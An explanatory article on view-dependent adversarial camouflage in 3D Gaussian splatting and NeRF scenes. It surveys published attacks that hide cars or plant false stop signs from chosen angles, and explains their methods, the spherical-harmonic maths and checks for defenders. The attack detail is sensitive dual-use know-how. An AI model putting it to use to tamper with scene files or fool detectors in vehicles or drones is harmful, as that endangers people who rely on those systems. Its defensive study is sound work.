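# View-dependent camouflage: adversarial appearance visible only from certain angles, and how to check for it

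## What view-dependent camouflage is

View-dependent camouflage is misleading appearance that is visible from some directions but not others. It is a security problem for computer vision, and it can occur on physical surfaces or in digital 3D scenes whose appearance changes with the viewing angle. In both cases, a camera can record something that a careful person looking from elsewhere could not have noticed.

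In *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities*, Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025) used an attack they call CLOAK to build a digital scene containing a car. From ground level the car looks ordinary, from above its surface looks like road, and from directly behind it shows a stop sign. When they ran YOLOv8, a widely used object-detection program, on images of the scene, it found the car in 80 of 110 ordinary views and missed it in 78 of 80 overhead views.

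The set of viewing directions from which the misleading appearance shows is the target region. Often it is a cone around one direction. Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ComplicitSplat*, a second attack from the same group, write it as

R = {c : ∠(c, c_ref) ≤ δ}

where c is a camera position, c_ref is the reference position at the centre of the region, and δ is the largest angle away from it that still belongs. Put c_ref straight above the car and set δ to 30°. A drone 20° off the vertical is then inside the region, while a person standing a few metres away, who sees the roof at 80° or more off the vertical, is well outside. One object can have several target regions (the car has two, above and behind), but they cannot overlap, since a single view shows a single picture. A benign view is any view from outside the target region, in which the object looks as it should.

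### What a detector outputs, and how studies score an attack

A detector is a model that finds and names objects in an image. For each object it outputs a box, a class name such as "car" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The surrounding software drops every box whose score falls below a threshold, for instance 0.5. An attack that lowers a car's score from 0.6 to 0.4 therefore removes the car from the results, just as lowering the score to zero would. Three detector designs recur in this literature. YOLO models process the image in one pass, Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then names them, and DETR uses the transformer architecture.

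Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of cases in which the attack has its intended effect. Suppose a detector finds a clean car in 80 of 100 test pictures, and after tampering it misses the car in 60 of those 80. The ASR is 60/80, or 75%. The other 20 pictures don't count because the detector missed the car in them even without tampering. ComplicitSplat calculates ASR the same way. Its ASR of 65.42% for a car disguised as grass means the detector failed in 333 of the 509 views in which it had found the untouched car.

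AP@0.5, average precision at an overlap of one half, scores a detector over a whole set of pictures. A predicted box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. For example, if the true box is 100 by 100 pixels, a predicted box of the same size that is 20 pixels too far to the right shares 8,000 of the 12,000 pixels covered, or 0.67, and counts as correct. At 40 pixels too far, it shares 6,000 of 14,000, or 0.43, and counts as wrong.

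The next step is to rank the boxes by confidence. Suppose the pictures contain four cars and the detector outputs four boxes, ranked right, right, wrong, right. Each right box scores the share of boxes up to and including it that are right: 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. The car the detector never found scores zero. AP is the sum of these scores divided by the four cars, or 0.69 (some papers print 69). If camouflage removes the second box, the order becomes right, wrong, right, and AP drops to (1/1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42.

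Either score needs to be compared with a baseline for an untouched car from the same angles. Hull and colleagues don't report one for the 80 overhead positions in the CLOAK count. Some of the 78 misses would probably have happened anyway, because detectors do worse from steep angles even on untouched cars. *3D Gaussian Splatting Driven Multi-View Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflage Generation* (Lou, Jia and colleagues, 2025) measured this on a clean car in a driving simulator, where the AP@0.5 of Faster R-CNN was 91.30 with the camera pitched at 20° and 65.46 at 60°. The paper left out steeper angles because detectors with the usual training perform poorly there. ComplicitSplat does report a baseline, and tampering still lowered the score: for YOLOv8 and a car seen from overhead, AP@0.5 fell from an already low 0.31 to 0.02.

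A second difficulty, specific to this kind of attack, is that average scores can hide it. If a car is photographed every 10° around a full circle and a narrow camouflage hides it in one of the 36 pictures, the detector still finds it in 35 of them, or 97%, which looks healthy. The failure shows up only when scores are split by direction. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) report results in bins of distance and angle, and call the set of conditions under which an attack succeeds its "operational envelope".

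### How it differs from other adversarial camouflage

Adversarial camouflage more often aims for one pattern that works from every angle. Lou and colleagues used stickers to put such a pattern on a full-size car, and the AP@0.5 of Faster R-CNN fell from 88.48 to 25.67. Their method, PGA, changes only the part of each colour that stays the same from all directions, so every camera records the same pattern. An inspector may not recognise such a pattern as an attack, but can see it from any side.

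A flat printed patch also differs from view-dependent camouflage, but is easier to confuse with it because the patch's effect can fade as the viewer moves to the side. Yuan and Zhang tested printed patches against an image classifier, a model that gives one label to a whole picture. They stuck the patches to seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a binder, and photographed each from an average of about 300 positions. At less than a metre, ASR was 62.57% within 15° of head-on, 30.22% between 15° and 45°, and 0.19% beyond that. ASR did not fall this way between one and three metres, where it was still 66.89% beyond 45°. Defenders therefore can't rely on an oblique view to defeat a patch.

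When a patch becomes less effective at an angle or from a distance, it is because the patch covers fewer pixels in the image. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the rescaling mixes neighbouring colours and smooths away the fine detail that the attack depends on. Attackers treat this as a defect, and *AngleRoCL* (Ji, Fu and colleagues, 2025) starts from patches that make a detector report a stop sign only from near the front and aims to widen that range.

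View-dependent camouflage is designed to look different from different angles. From 60° to the side, the patch on the binder is still visible as a patch, but the road texture on the car is gone. A detector failing from one angle and working from the next doesn't prove that an object has view-dependent camouflage, since a patch or difficulty with steep views produces the same test results. The inspector has to find out whether the object's appearance changed by more than perspective and lighting can explain.

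### From photographs to a scene

The digital attacks depend on methods that turn a set of photographs into a scene from which a computer can render new views. *NeRF* (Mildenhall, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the neural radiance field (NeRF), which stores the scene in a neural network. The network takes five numbers, three for a point in space and two for the direction of view, and returns a density and a colour. To render a new view, the renderer follows a ray through each pixel, queries the network at points along it and blends the results. A later survey, also titled *NeRF* (2022), describes a restriction in this design that lets colour, but not density, depend on the direction of view, so the scene's colours can change as the camera moves while its shape stays the same.

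3D Gaussian splatting (3DGS) does the same job without a neural network. It stores the scene as a long list of soft coloured blobs, called Gaussians (Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues, 2023, *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering*).

1. Someone photographs a static scene from many sides. Standard software works out where each camera stood and, as a by-product, produces a sparse cloud of 3D points.
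2. Each point becomes a Gaussian with a position, a shape, an opacity and a colour that may vary with viewing direction (through spherical harmonics, smooth functions of direction).
3. The program renders the scene from the position of one of the photographs, compares the result with the photograph and adjusts the Gaussians to reduce the difference. It repeats this many times, adding Gaussians and occasionally removing some. The scenes that Kerbl and colleagues tested ended up with one to five million.
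4. For a new view, the renderer projects the Gaussians onto the image, sorts them by depth and blends them from front to back.

The blending follows one formula, which NeRF shares:

C = c₁α₁ + c₂α₂(1 − α₁) + c₃α₃(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) + …

Here C is the colour of the pixel, and cᵢ and αᵢ are the colour and opacity of the i-th Gaussian along the line of sight, counted from the camera. A red Gaussian of opacity 0.8 in front of a fully opaque blue one gives a pixel that is 80% red and 20% blue. Because each cᵢ can depend on the viewing direction, the pixel can change colour with the angle even if nothing in the scene moves.

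The only goal of step 3 is to match the photographs, and it doesn't require them to show the same object. If the overhead photographs show road where the side photographs show a car, the procedure varies the colours by viewing angle to match both as closely as it can.

3DGS became popular because it is fast. Kerbl and colleagues rendered scenes at full high-definition resolution at 30 or more frames a second, and 51 minutes of training gave them slightly better quality than the best earlier method, which needed up to 48 hours. People now share scenes as ordinary files. ComplicitSplat names two sites that offer them for download, Polycam and SuperSplat, and notes that the source photographs are often unavailable, so recipients cannot compare the scene with them. It lists uses including autonomous driving, robot navigation and grasping, generating training data, and testing perception in simulation.

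Rendered scenes are attractive for testing because repeating a road experiment from many camera positions is laborious and can be dangerous. Yuan and Zhang rebuilt 28 driving scenes from the Waymo dataset, recorded by vehicle-mounted cameras, and rendered 2,457 views of each. Compared with real photographs, the rendered scenes overstated the patches' success at distances of three metres or more. Near head-on, the patches succeeded 42.17% of the time in the rendered scenes and 24.70% in the photographs. Still, the more a team relies on such scenes instead of road tests, the more a tampered file can distort what it believes about its detector.

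Showing different things to different viewers is an older idea than 3DGS. *DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018) used lenticular printing, the technique behind postcards that flip between two images, to make traffic signs that show the driver one sign and the car's camera another. IPA-NeRF (2024) hid illusory content in NeRF scenes, visible only from selected angles. By 2024 researchers were also attacking 3DGS, but with other aims. One attack increased the computing resources needed to build a scene, and another made an image classifier mislabel objects. *StealthAttack* (2025) then planted illusions in 3DGS for a chosen view but, according to Hull and colleagues, judged its success only by image similarity. CLOAK and ComplicitSplat, which are also view-dependent, tested whether a detector fails.

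### Who looks from where

The supplier, the inspector and the perception system usually view the same object or file from different angles. The supplier delivers the car, sign or scene. The inspector decides whether to accept it, and might be a guard who walks around a vehicle or an engineer who rotates a downloaded scene in a viewer for a minute. The perception system consists of the detector and its cameras, real or simulated, and its viewpoints depend on its job, such as looking down from a drone or along the road from a car.

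The attacker wants the target region to include at least one direction the system uses and none that the inspector uses. This is impossible if the inspector covers every direction the system uses, because any system direction in the target region would then also be one of the inspector's. A multi-angle check, which views the same object from several chosen directions and compares the results, is based on this reasoning. The reasoning covers only direction. An inspector can look from the right direction and still miss the adversarial appearance, and distance and image sharpness also matter.

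The supplier of a scene file may be honest, since someone else can alter the file later. ComplicitSplat assumes an attacker who has only a downloaded scene file, tampers with it and relies on others to use the altered version. The attacker doesn't need the original photographs or access to the detector's inner workings, but does need a fair guess about where the cameras will be, which is not hard for overhead surveillance or roadside signs. Hull and colleagues limit their claims to digital files and leave physical copies to future work, so their results provide little evidence about what someone could do to a real car with paint.

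### Hiding an object and making a false one appear

View-dependent camouflage can cause harm by hiding a real object, as the road texture hides the car from above, or by making a false one appear, as the stop sign does at the rear. The stop-sign patches that Ji and colleagues study also make a false object appear, though they are flat. Some attacks do both at once. When a real stop sign shows a clock face, the detector no longer reports the sign and may report a clock instead. ASR as ComplicitSplat defines it counts missed and misnamed objects together, so readers cannot tell from the figure alone which harm occurred.

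A defender has to distinguish camouflage that hides an object from camouflage that creates a false one, because they leave different evidence. When an object is hidden, the affected view may contain no box to follow up, and only another view or a record of what should be there can reveal that the object is missing. A false object leaves a box at a definite place, so the defender can check whether other views show the same thing there.

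The rule for combining views also affects hidden objects and false objects differently. Suppose one camera is inside the target region and another is outside it. If the system accepts an object that either camera detects, it finds the hidden car but also accepts the false stop sign, so a vehicle may brake unnecessarily. If the system requires both cameras to detect an object, it rejects the false sign but still misses the car, so the vehicle may hit it.

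## How a 3D scene file shows different things from different directions

A 3DGS scene can look different from different directions because each Gaussian's colour can vary with the viewing angle, and because some Gaussians can block others. Both happen in ordinary scenes, and an attacker can use either for view-dependent camouflage.

### Colour as a weighted sum

Colour in a digital image has three channels: red, green and blue. For each channel, a 3DGS file stores a short list of numbers per Gaussian, and the renderer turns the list into a brightness for the current viewing direction d:

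c(d) = k₁Y₁(d) + k₂Y₂(d) + … + kₙYₙ(d)

The Ys are spherical harmonics (SH), functions of direction that are the same for every Gaussian in every scene. The ks are weights, called coefficients. Each Gaussian has its own coefficients, which the fitting procedure sets.

The functions come in groups, numbered by degree. Degree 0 is a single constant. Degree 1 adds three functions, one for each axis (up-down, left-right and front-back), each positive on one side of the sphere of directions and negative on the other. Degree 2 adds five functions and degree 3 adds seven, and these change sign more often. A Gaussian of SH degree L uses every function up to that degree, so it has (L+1)² coefficients per channel.

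| SH degree | Coefficients per channel | Coefficients for all three channels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 9 | 27 |
| 3 | 16 | 48 |

Hull and colleagues call degree 2 typical in the ComplicitSplat paper, but the original method by Kerbl and colleagues used degrees 0 to 3 in its full version. Wang, Chen and Yi (2025), in *SG-Splatting*, also describe 3DGS as relying on third-degree SH, and criticise the storage this takes. Rerun, a viewer for 3D data, defaults to degree 3, according to its *spherical harmonics degree* documentation. A defender should therefore expect 48 colour numbers per Gaussian, not the 27 that degree 2 needs. A scene of one million Gaussians then has 48 million colour numbers, far too many for anyone to review by reading.

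### A worked example

Take one Gaussian on the bonnet of a car and one colour channel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The car's paint has the value 0.6 and asphalt has the value 0.4. An attacker wants the Gaussian to match the paint from the side and the asphalt from directly above. Degree 1 is enough for that:

c(θ) = 0.6 − 0.2 cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the viewing direction and the vertical. As a weighted sum, the formula is 2.13 times the constant function (0.282 everywhere) minus 0.41 times the vertical degree-1 function (0.489 cos θ). The other two degree-1 coefficients are zero.

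| Angle from the vertical | Value of the channel | Share of the change present |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (directly above) | 0.40 | 100% |
| 30° | 0.43 | 87% |
| 45° | 0.46 | 71% |
| 60° | 0.50 | 50% |
| 90° (from the side) | 0.60 | 0% |

If the target region is a cone of 30° around the vertical, a camera at 45° is well outside it but still records most of the change. Someone looking down from a balcony would see a discoloured bonnet. The formula also gives 0.8 from directly below, because a degree-1 function that falls in one direction has to rise by the same amount in the opposite direction. This doesn't make the change easier to notice on a parked car, because nobody sees the bonnet from below.

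Hull and colleagues saw the same spillover when they fitted a scene only to the altered images. The false appearance spread into neighbouring views, so they had to include unaltered views in the fit, especially near the edge of the target region.

### How narrow the target region can be

Higher degrees allow sharper changes, but only up to a point. The mathematics comes from the earth sciences, where researchers want to study one region of a planet using data recorded as spherical harmonics. Simons, Dahlen and Wieczorek, in *Spatiospectral concentration on a sphere*, asked which function of limited degree is best confined to a given region. They measured confinement by the ratio

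λ = (energy inside the region) / (energy over the whole sphere)

where energy is the square of the function, added up over all directions. The ratio λ is always below 1, because no function of limited degree can be zero everywhere outside a region. Some leakage is therefore unavoidable.

For degree L, the calculation produces (L+1)² independent functions, ranked from the best confined to the worst. They are called Slepian functions, after David Slepian, who solved the equivalent problem for signals in time in the 1960s. Simons and colleagues showed that their λ values add up to

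N = (L+1)² × A / 4π

where A is the area of the region on a sphere of radius 1, and 4π is the area of the whole sphere. Most λ values tend to lie near 1 or near 0, so N is roughly the number of functions that fit well inside the region. A cone of half-angle Θ covers a share (1 − cos Θ)/2 of the sphere, a formula given in *A Unified Approach to Scalar, Vector, and Tensor Slepian Functions* (2021). Putting the two together gives

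N = (L+1)² (1 − cos Θ) / 2

When N is well below 1, no function can concentrate well inside the cone. The λ values are all positive and add up to N, so the largest can't exceed N. For degree 3 and a cone of 15°, N is 0.27, so any degree-3 function has at least 73% of its energy outside the cone. Setting N to 1 gives the narrowest cone in which a function can concentrate reasonably well, which is about 60° for degree 1, 39° for degree 2 and 29° for degree 3.

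Those angles understate how wide a cone the attacker needs. Solving the equations for degrees 2 and 3 at N = 1 shows that the best function has only about 65% of its energy inside the cone. Getting a little over 90% inside takes a cone of about 60° for degree 2 and 45° for degree 3. Simons and colleagues work through an example with degree 18 and a 40° cone, where N is about 42 and many functions have more than 90% of their energy inside. But a degree-18 Gaussian would need 361 coefficients per channel, far more than 3DGS files store.

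Leakage of 35% can be hard to spot because it is spread over the fifteen sixteenths of the sphere outside the 29° cone. The root-mean-square colour change outside the cone is about a fifth of the change inside. If a channel shifts by 0.2 within the cone, it shifts by about 0.04 elsewhere, or 10 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The leak is strongest just outside the cone, so an inspector has the best chance of noticing it there.

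All of this is a rule of thumb for one Gaussian, and it does not bound what a whole scene can do. The ratio λ weights leakage equally in every direction, but the attacker only cares about directions from which someone looks. A function that leaks mostly down into the ground hides the adversarial appearance well despite its poor λ. The attacker also doesn't need the colours to change sharply between viewing angles, because a detector can miss the car before they have changed completely.

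A bigger gap in the rule comes from how Gaussians combine. Each Gaussian's share of a pixel changes with viewing direction, as some Gaussians come to block others, and this can produce much sharper changes in color than SH alone can. If the shares were fixed, adding more Gaussians wouldn't get around the rule, since a sum of degree-3 functions is still a degree-3 function.

The rule also applies only to files that store colour as SH. Wang and colleagues replace SH with spherical Gaussians, each of which is a single bump of colour around a chosen direction. Each bump's width is adjustable, so the 29° figure doesn't apply to that format.

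### Hiding content with geometry

Someone standing on the ground can't see the roof of a car, so a road texture there is hidden from them even if every Gaussian in it has one fixed colour. Hull and colleagues acknowledge this for the car in their CLOAK attack. Some of the concealment in that example therefore doesn't depend on SH, but SH does contribute, since the paper shows one Gaussian that turns from green in a side view to grey in an overhead view.

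Blocking also works for surfaces other than roofs. Suppose a red Gaussian is in front of a blue one, and each has an opacity of 0.9. By the blending formula, a camera on the red side records 90% red, 9% blue and 1% of whatever lies behind. A camera on the opposite side records 90% blue and 9% red. Neither Gaussian changes colour, so both could be of degree 0. Any thin panel can show a different face on each side in this way.

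A Gaussian's shape also affects how it looks from different directions. Kerbl and colleagues let the fitting procedure stretch and flatten each Gaussian separately along three axes, so many end up as thin discs or needles. A disc that is twenty times as wide as it is thick covers about twenty times as many pixels face-on as edge-on. Content made of discs that all face the same way shrinks to thin lines as the viewer moves round to the side, although the stored opacity of each disc never changes.

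Geometry can also produce a narrower target region than SH can. For example, vertical window-blind slats 10 cm deep and 2 cm apart hide the wall behind them from anyone more than about 11° to either side, whereas a single degree-3 Gaussian can't concentrate well in a cone much narrower than 29°. The drawback for an attacker is that slats add objects to the scene, which a viewer can see from the side.

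A scene whose colours vary little with direction therefore isn't necessarily safe, and camouflage won't necessarily fade in and out smoothly. Sudden changes aren't proof of tampering either. Kerbl and colleagues saw "popping" in their own untampered scenes, where large Gaussians abruptly switched depth order as the camera moved. They report that this tends to happen in regions with view-dependent appearance, which are the regions an inspector would be examining.

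### What happens when the SH degree is lowered

If SH makes the camouflage possible, one defence is to lower the SH degree. Hull and colleagues tested this by fitting the car disguised as grass at degrees 2, 1 and 0, then running six detectors on each version from the same camera positions. The table gives AP@0.5, and a lower score means the detector misses the car more often.

| Detector | Untouched car | Tampered, degree 2 | Tampered, degree 1 | Tampered, degree 0 |
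|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| YOLOv5 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| YOLOv8 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| YOLOv11 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| DETR | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

The attack is about as strong at degree 0 as at degree 2. Only DETR recovers noticeably, from 0.11 to 0.20, still well below its score of 0.35 for the untouched car. Hull and colleagues conclude that a defender can't stop the attack by retraining the scene at a lower degree. They didn't test degree 3, the setting of the original method, but the scores vary so little between degrees that a different result there seems unlikely.

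The experiment measures how well the camouflage works inside the target region, but not whether the car still looks normal from outside it, which is where the degree ought to matter. At degree 0 every Gaussian has one colour, so a patch of bonnet that looks like grass from above must also look like grass from the side. Hull and colleagues gave errors in the altered views 10 to 25 times as much weight as errors in the benign views, so a Gaussian limited to one colour would tend to end up grass-coloured. That would explain why the detectors kept failing at degree 0, and it would also mean that the bonnet looked wrong to anyone walking past. The paper doesn't report benign views at each degree, so this is an inference.

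A second experiment by Hull and colleagues does look at benign views, but it varies whether the fit includes the unaltered views. They measured how far the tampered scene drifted from the original using LPIPS, a score of visual difference on which 0 means identical. For a horse disguised as a zebra, the score just outside the target region was 0.363 without the unaltered views and 0.065 with them. Further away, it was 0.267 and 0.078. For a green couch, the scores were 0.178 and 0.019 just outside the region, and 0.334 and 0.043 further away. The paper describes the drift as strongest near the region's edge, which is true of the horse but not of the couch.

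These figures show that fitting to unaltered views keeps the rest of the scene looking normal. Hull and colleagues add that SH enables the concealment. This is plausible for surfaces that both the attacker's cameras and the inspector can see, but neither experiment separates the effect of SH from that of geometry. Separating them would require repeating the comparison of benign views with SH at degree 0.

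A defender who has only the finished file can lower the degree more crudely by deleting the higher coefficients or setting the renderer to ignore them. Each Gaussian then shows its base colour, which is the average of its colour over all directions, because every SH function above degree 0 averages to zero over the sphere. In the worked example, 0.6 − 0.2 cos θ becomes 0.6 from every direction, so the asphalt colour disappears and the bonnet looks like paint from above as well as from the side. Retraining at degree 0 would probably have the opposite effect.

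This removes only the camouflage that relies on SH. A road texture on the roof may survive, because the Gaussians there can have an asphalt base colour. Image quality also falls. When Kerbl and colleagues fitted three scenes without SH, the average match to the photographs fell from 26.05 to 25.35 decibels, or about 17% more squared error. Deleting coefficients afterwards is likely to be worse, because the fitting procedure set the base colour to work in combination with the other terms. A reply in a PlayCanvas graphics engine forum thread, *[SOLVED] About SH of gaussian splatting*, advises against it for that reason.

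The base colour can be badly wrong in a scene nobody has tampered with. Photographs constrain only the sum of all the terms, and only in the directions they were taken from. Kerbl and colleagues found that if whole directions are missing, the fit can produce a completely incorrect base colour and compensate for it with the other coefficients. To reduce the problem, they fit the base colour alone at first, then add the other coefficients one degree at a time, after every 1,000 rounds of adjustment. An odd colour that appears only after someone removes the other coefficients from the file is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

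The more serious risk is that the inspector lowers the degree without knowing it. One browser-based viewer originally ignored SH, according to the Radiance Fields news item *Spherical Harmonics added to three.js library, GaussianSplats3D*. When the viewer's developer added degrees 1 and 2, the default stayed at 0. Rerun defaults to 3 but offers lower settings to make rendering faster. An inspector using a viewer set to degree 0 could look at the car from directly above, the right direction, and see ordinary paint, while the detector receives images rendered at degree 3, in which the car looks like road. The inspector needs to use the same SH degree as the images the detector receives.

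### Why photographs don't settle the shape

So far the car has had a known shape, but the fitting procedure has to estimate shape and colour together from the photographs, which alone may not determine either. This is called the shape-radiance ambiguity. Radiance is the light that leaves a point in a given direction.

Zhang, Riegler and colleagues (2020), in *NeRF++*, demonstrated this with a toy bulldozer. They fixed the object's shape in a neural radiance field to a plain sphere. They traced the line of sight through each pixel of the training images to the point where it met the sphere, then trained the network to give that point the pixel's colour when viewed from that direction. With 50 training images, the sphere reproduced the bulldozer very well from the original camera positions but very poorly from new ones.

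The trick works because each point on the sphere can show a different colour to each camera. *Addressing the Shape-Radiance Ambiguity in View-Dependent Radiance Fields* (2022) illustrates this with a single point on a false surface that matches the colours that three cameras record, although their lines of sight meet the real surface at three separate places. If colour can change sharply enough with direction, almost any shape will fit a given set of photographs.

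Ordinary reconstructions usually avoid this. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because a wrong shape needs colours that change rapidly with direction, while colours on the right shape change slowly or, on a matt surface, not at all. The standard NeRF network has little capacity for rapid changes with direction, which pushes it towards the right shape. To test this explanation, they replaced it with a network that treated direction and position alike. On one scanned object, the match to new views between the training cameras fell from 33.47 to 28.55 decibels, and for views beyond them it fell from 28.41 to 21.65. The drops were smaller for two other objects.

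The low SH degree of a 3DGS file should help in a similar way, since 16 coefficients per channel can't produce rapid changes either, but it isn't a guarantee. Kerbl and colleagues note that their procedure sometimes puts geometry in the wrong place and has to be able to move or delete it. They also report stray Gaussians, known as floaters, that collect near the input cameras. For NeRF, *Reducing Shape-Radiance Ambiguity in Radiance Fields with a Closed-Form Color Estimation Method* (Fang, Song and colleagues, 2023) still treats the problem as inherent in fitting to photographs, and adds a separate constraint on the shape.

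Because of this ambiguity, a good match to the source photographs gives a defender little information about the scene from other directions. The sphere matched all 50 of its training images. Tampered photographs can also lead to false content being stored in the file in more than one way. If the overhead pictures show road where the car should be, the fit can give the car's Gaussians a colour that changes with direction, place road-coloured Gaussians above the car where only the overhead cameras see them, or do some of each. Checking only the SH coefficients could miss the added Gaussians, and checking only the shape could miss the colour change.

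A defender can't forbid colour that changes with direction, because ordinary scenes need it. Real car paint is glossy, with highlights that move as the viewer moves, and it reflects the sky from one angle and the street from another. The 0.7 decibels that Kerbl and colleagues gained from SH came from effects like these, in scenes nobody had tampered with. An inspector should therefore expect large higher-degree coefficients on a car, and has to examine what the changing colours depict.

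## What attacks on 3D scenes have shown

Researchers have made 3D scenes show false content from chosen directions in at least six ways. Each attack alters the source photographs, the training run or the finished file. Some studies ran detectors on the tampered scene, while others only compared images, and a close match to the attacker's picture doesn't prove that a detector would fail.

CLOAK alters the photographs. *IPA-NeRF* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and *StealthAttack* do too, but they also interfere with the training. *GaussTrap* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who runs the whole training and then publishes the result. ComplicitSplat alters a finished file, as does DAGGER, which Hull and colleagues present in the same paper as CLOAK.

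| Attack | What the attacker alters | Access to the detector | Main measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOAK | Photographs | Not needed | Detections by YOLOv8 |
| IPA-NeRF | Photographs, repeatedly during training | Not needed | Image similarity |
| StealthAttack | Photographs and the starting points of the fit | Not needed | Image similarity |
| GaussTrap | The whole training run | Not needed | Image similarity |
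| ComplicitSplat | Finished file | Not needed | Detections by six detectors |
| DAGGER | Finished file | Needed | Examples with Faster R-CNN |

### What the attacker has to control

In CLOAK, the attacker controls only the training pictures. Hull and colleagues rendered a computer model of a car from 210 camera positions on a hemisphere, changing the car's surface depending on the position. The car looks normal in 110 pictures, has the road texture in 80 taken from overhead, and shows the stop sign in 20 taken from directly behind. Ordinary 3DGS training on these pictures reproduced all three appearances.

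Altering a single photograph works much less well. *StealthAttack* tested this on seven photographed scenes, replacing the picture from one camera with a version containing a false object. After training, the object was practically absent from the rendered view. The view's similarity to the attacker's picture was 13.22 decibels, compared with 13.21 for an unaltered scene.

These figures are peak signal-to-noise ratios (PSNR), the usual measure of how closely two images match. At 13 decibels, the typical (root-mean-square) error of a pixel is about 22% of the full brightness range. The error is 10% at 20 decibels, about 3% at 30, and 1% at 40.

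The single false picture fails because neighbouring cameras cover the same part of the scene, and the fit treats a picture inconsistent with theirs as noise. CLOAK probably avoids this because its 80 overhead pictures are consistent with one another. Overlapping photographs therefore partly protect a defender, but only against an attacker who controls few of them.

Jiang and colleagues attack a NeRF by changing many photographs slightly instead of changing one completely. They change no pixel value by more than 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. They first train a copy of the network to produce the attacker's picture at one viewpoint. They then render the training views from this copy, trim the differences to the permitted size and train the real network on the results. They repeat this cycle 1,000 times. The paper describes the attack as a change to the training photographs alone, but someone has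 to build this loop into the training program. Supplying one fixed set of altered photographs would be a different and probably weaker attack.

StealthAttack overcomes the resistance of 3DGS by placing coloured Gaussians in front of the attacked camera, in parts of space that the other cameras don't cover or that existing objects hide from them. It also adds random noise to the other photographs early in training and then fades it out. The noise makes those photographs less consistent with one another while the false object forms. The paper counts an attack as successful if the false object matches the attacker's picture at more than 25 decibels and ordinary views lose no more than 3 decibels. Placement alone succeeded in six of the seven scenes, and placement with noise in all seven.

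The same method did worse on Tanks & Temples, another set of photographed scenes, where the average match was 21.33 decibels, below the paper's threshold. On a third set, the match depended heavily on how much the cameras' views overlapped. It was 29.94 decibels when the attacked camera covered the part of the scene that other cameras covered least, and 17.53 when it covered the part they covered most. A recipient who has only the finished file can't tell how much the photographs overlapped.

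Hong and colleagues exploit the step in which the 3DGS program adds Gaussians where the fit is still poor. The attacker's picture differs greatly from the real scene, so training on it makes the program add many tiny Gaussians in front of that camera. The attack alternates this with training on the original photographs and on views a few degrees away, rendered from a clean copy of the scene. On the Mip-NeRF 360 dataset of photographed scenes, the attacked view matched the attacker's picture at 37.74 decibels, an error of little more than 1%. Letting the program add Gaussians for longer improved the result, which is consistent with the attack relying on this step. The attack can weaken if objects block much of the attacked view or the view is far from the original cameras.

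The extra Gaussians didn't make the file suspiciously large. In one comparison by Hong and colleagues, the poisoned scene had fewer Gaussians than the clean one (726,768 versus 972,896) because the program removed transparent Gaussians elsewhere.

The ComplicitSplat attacker renders a downloaded scene from chosen positions and has an image generator edit the views inside the target region. Further training then pulls the scene towards the edited pictures. Hull and colleagues needed about 25 edited views per region, and the whole process took about 36 minutes per scene on one data-centre processor. The training minimises a sum of two terms:

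α × (difference from the edited pictures, inside the target region) + β × (difference from the original scene, outside it)

The weights α and β set how much each term counts. The second term keeps the benign views looking as they did. An attacker can get the original appearance from any direction from the downloaded scene, so keeping the source photographs private doesn't prevent this attack.

To use DAGGER, an attacker needs the finished scene file and full access to the detector. The program calculates how each colour coefficient affects the detector's output, then adjusts the coefficients to push the detector towards a chosen mistake. After 11 rounds, Faster R-CNN labelled a car as a person with more than 70% confidence. Hull and colleagues give examples like this but no success rate over many views. They also don't measure how the altered objects look from other directions, so their results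 are better evidence that someone can fool a detector by altering a scene file than that an inspector would miss the change.

### What changes outside the target region

An inspector usually sees only benign views, so concealment depends on how well the attack preserves them. The second term in ComplicitSplat's sum is mainly responsible for this, since the false appearance spills into neighbouring views without it. Hull and colleagues found that the change inside the target region was about equally large with and without the term, so the term confines the edit without weakening it much.

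Benign views still change somewhat. Compared with the original scene, the tampered car scored 26.06 decibels outside the target region, a typical error of about 13 steps on the scale of 0 to 255. A tampered chair changed far less, scoring 39.64 decibels, or about 3 steps. Someone with the original scene could easily measure these differences, but someone with only the tampered file may mistake a slight blur for an ordinary flaw in the reconstruction.

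Attacks on a single viewpoint also lower image quality at other viewpoints. In the IPA-NeRF experiments, new views of eight synthetic objects had a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR, a measure of how closely they match the true images) of 29.79 decibels before the attack. This fell to 26.89 when the hidden picture was an image of the Earth and to 26.10 when it was one called Starry. StealthAttack lowered the PSNR of ordinary views of the Mip-NeRF 360 scenes from 29.45 to 27.76 decibels. Neither loss has an obvious connection with the hidden picture.

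The width of the affected region varies much more. *StealthAttack* plots how much one poisoned kitchen-counter scene differs from the clean version as the camera moves away from the attacked view, and most of the change lies within about 5°. Hong and colleagues measured the same fading on Mip-NeRF 360. The poisoned scene's similarity to the clean one rose from 17.81 decibels at 1° from the attacked view to 22.36 at 4°, so the typical error fell gradually from about 13% to 8%. In the IPA-NeRF experiments with the Earth image, an error of about 8% remained even 13° to 15° away, although the attack tried to keep those views clean. The scenes differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

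A region of 5° is much narrower than the roughly 29° to which a single degree-3 Gaussian can concentrate its colour. One would expect such a narrow region from attacks that rely on where Gaussians are and what blocks them. A cone of 5° around one direction covers about one five-hundredth of all directions, while a cone of 30° covers one fifteenth.

An inspector is less likely to find the narrow cone by chance, but the attacker has to predict the system's camera position almost exactly. That is realistic for a fixed camera or a simulator that replays a set route, but much less so for a drone that may approach from anywhere. For such a drone, the wide overhead region of CLOAK or ComplicitSplat suits the attacker better.

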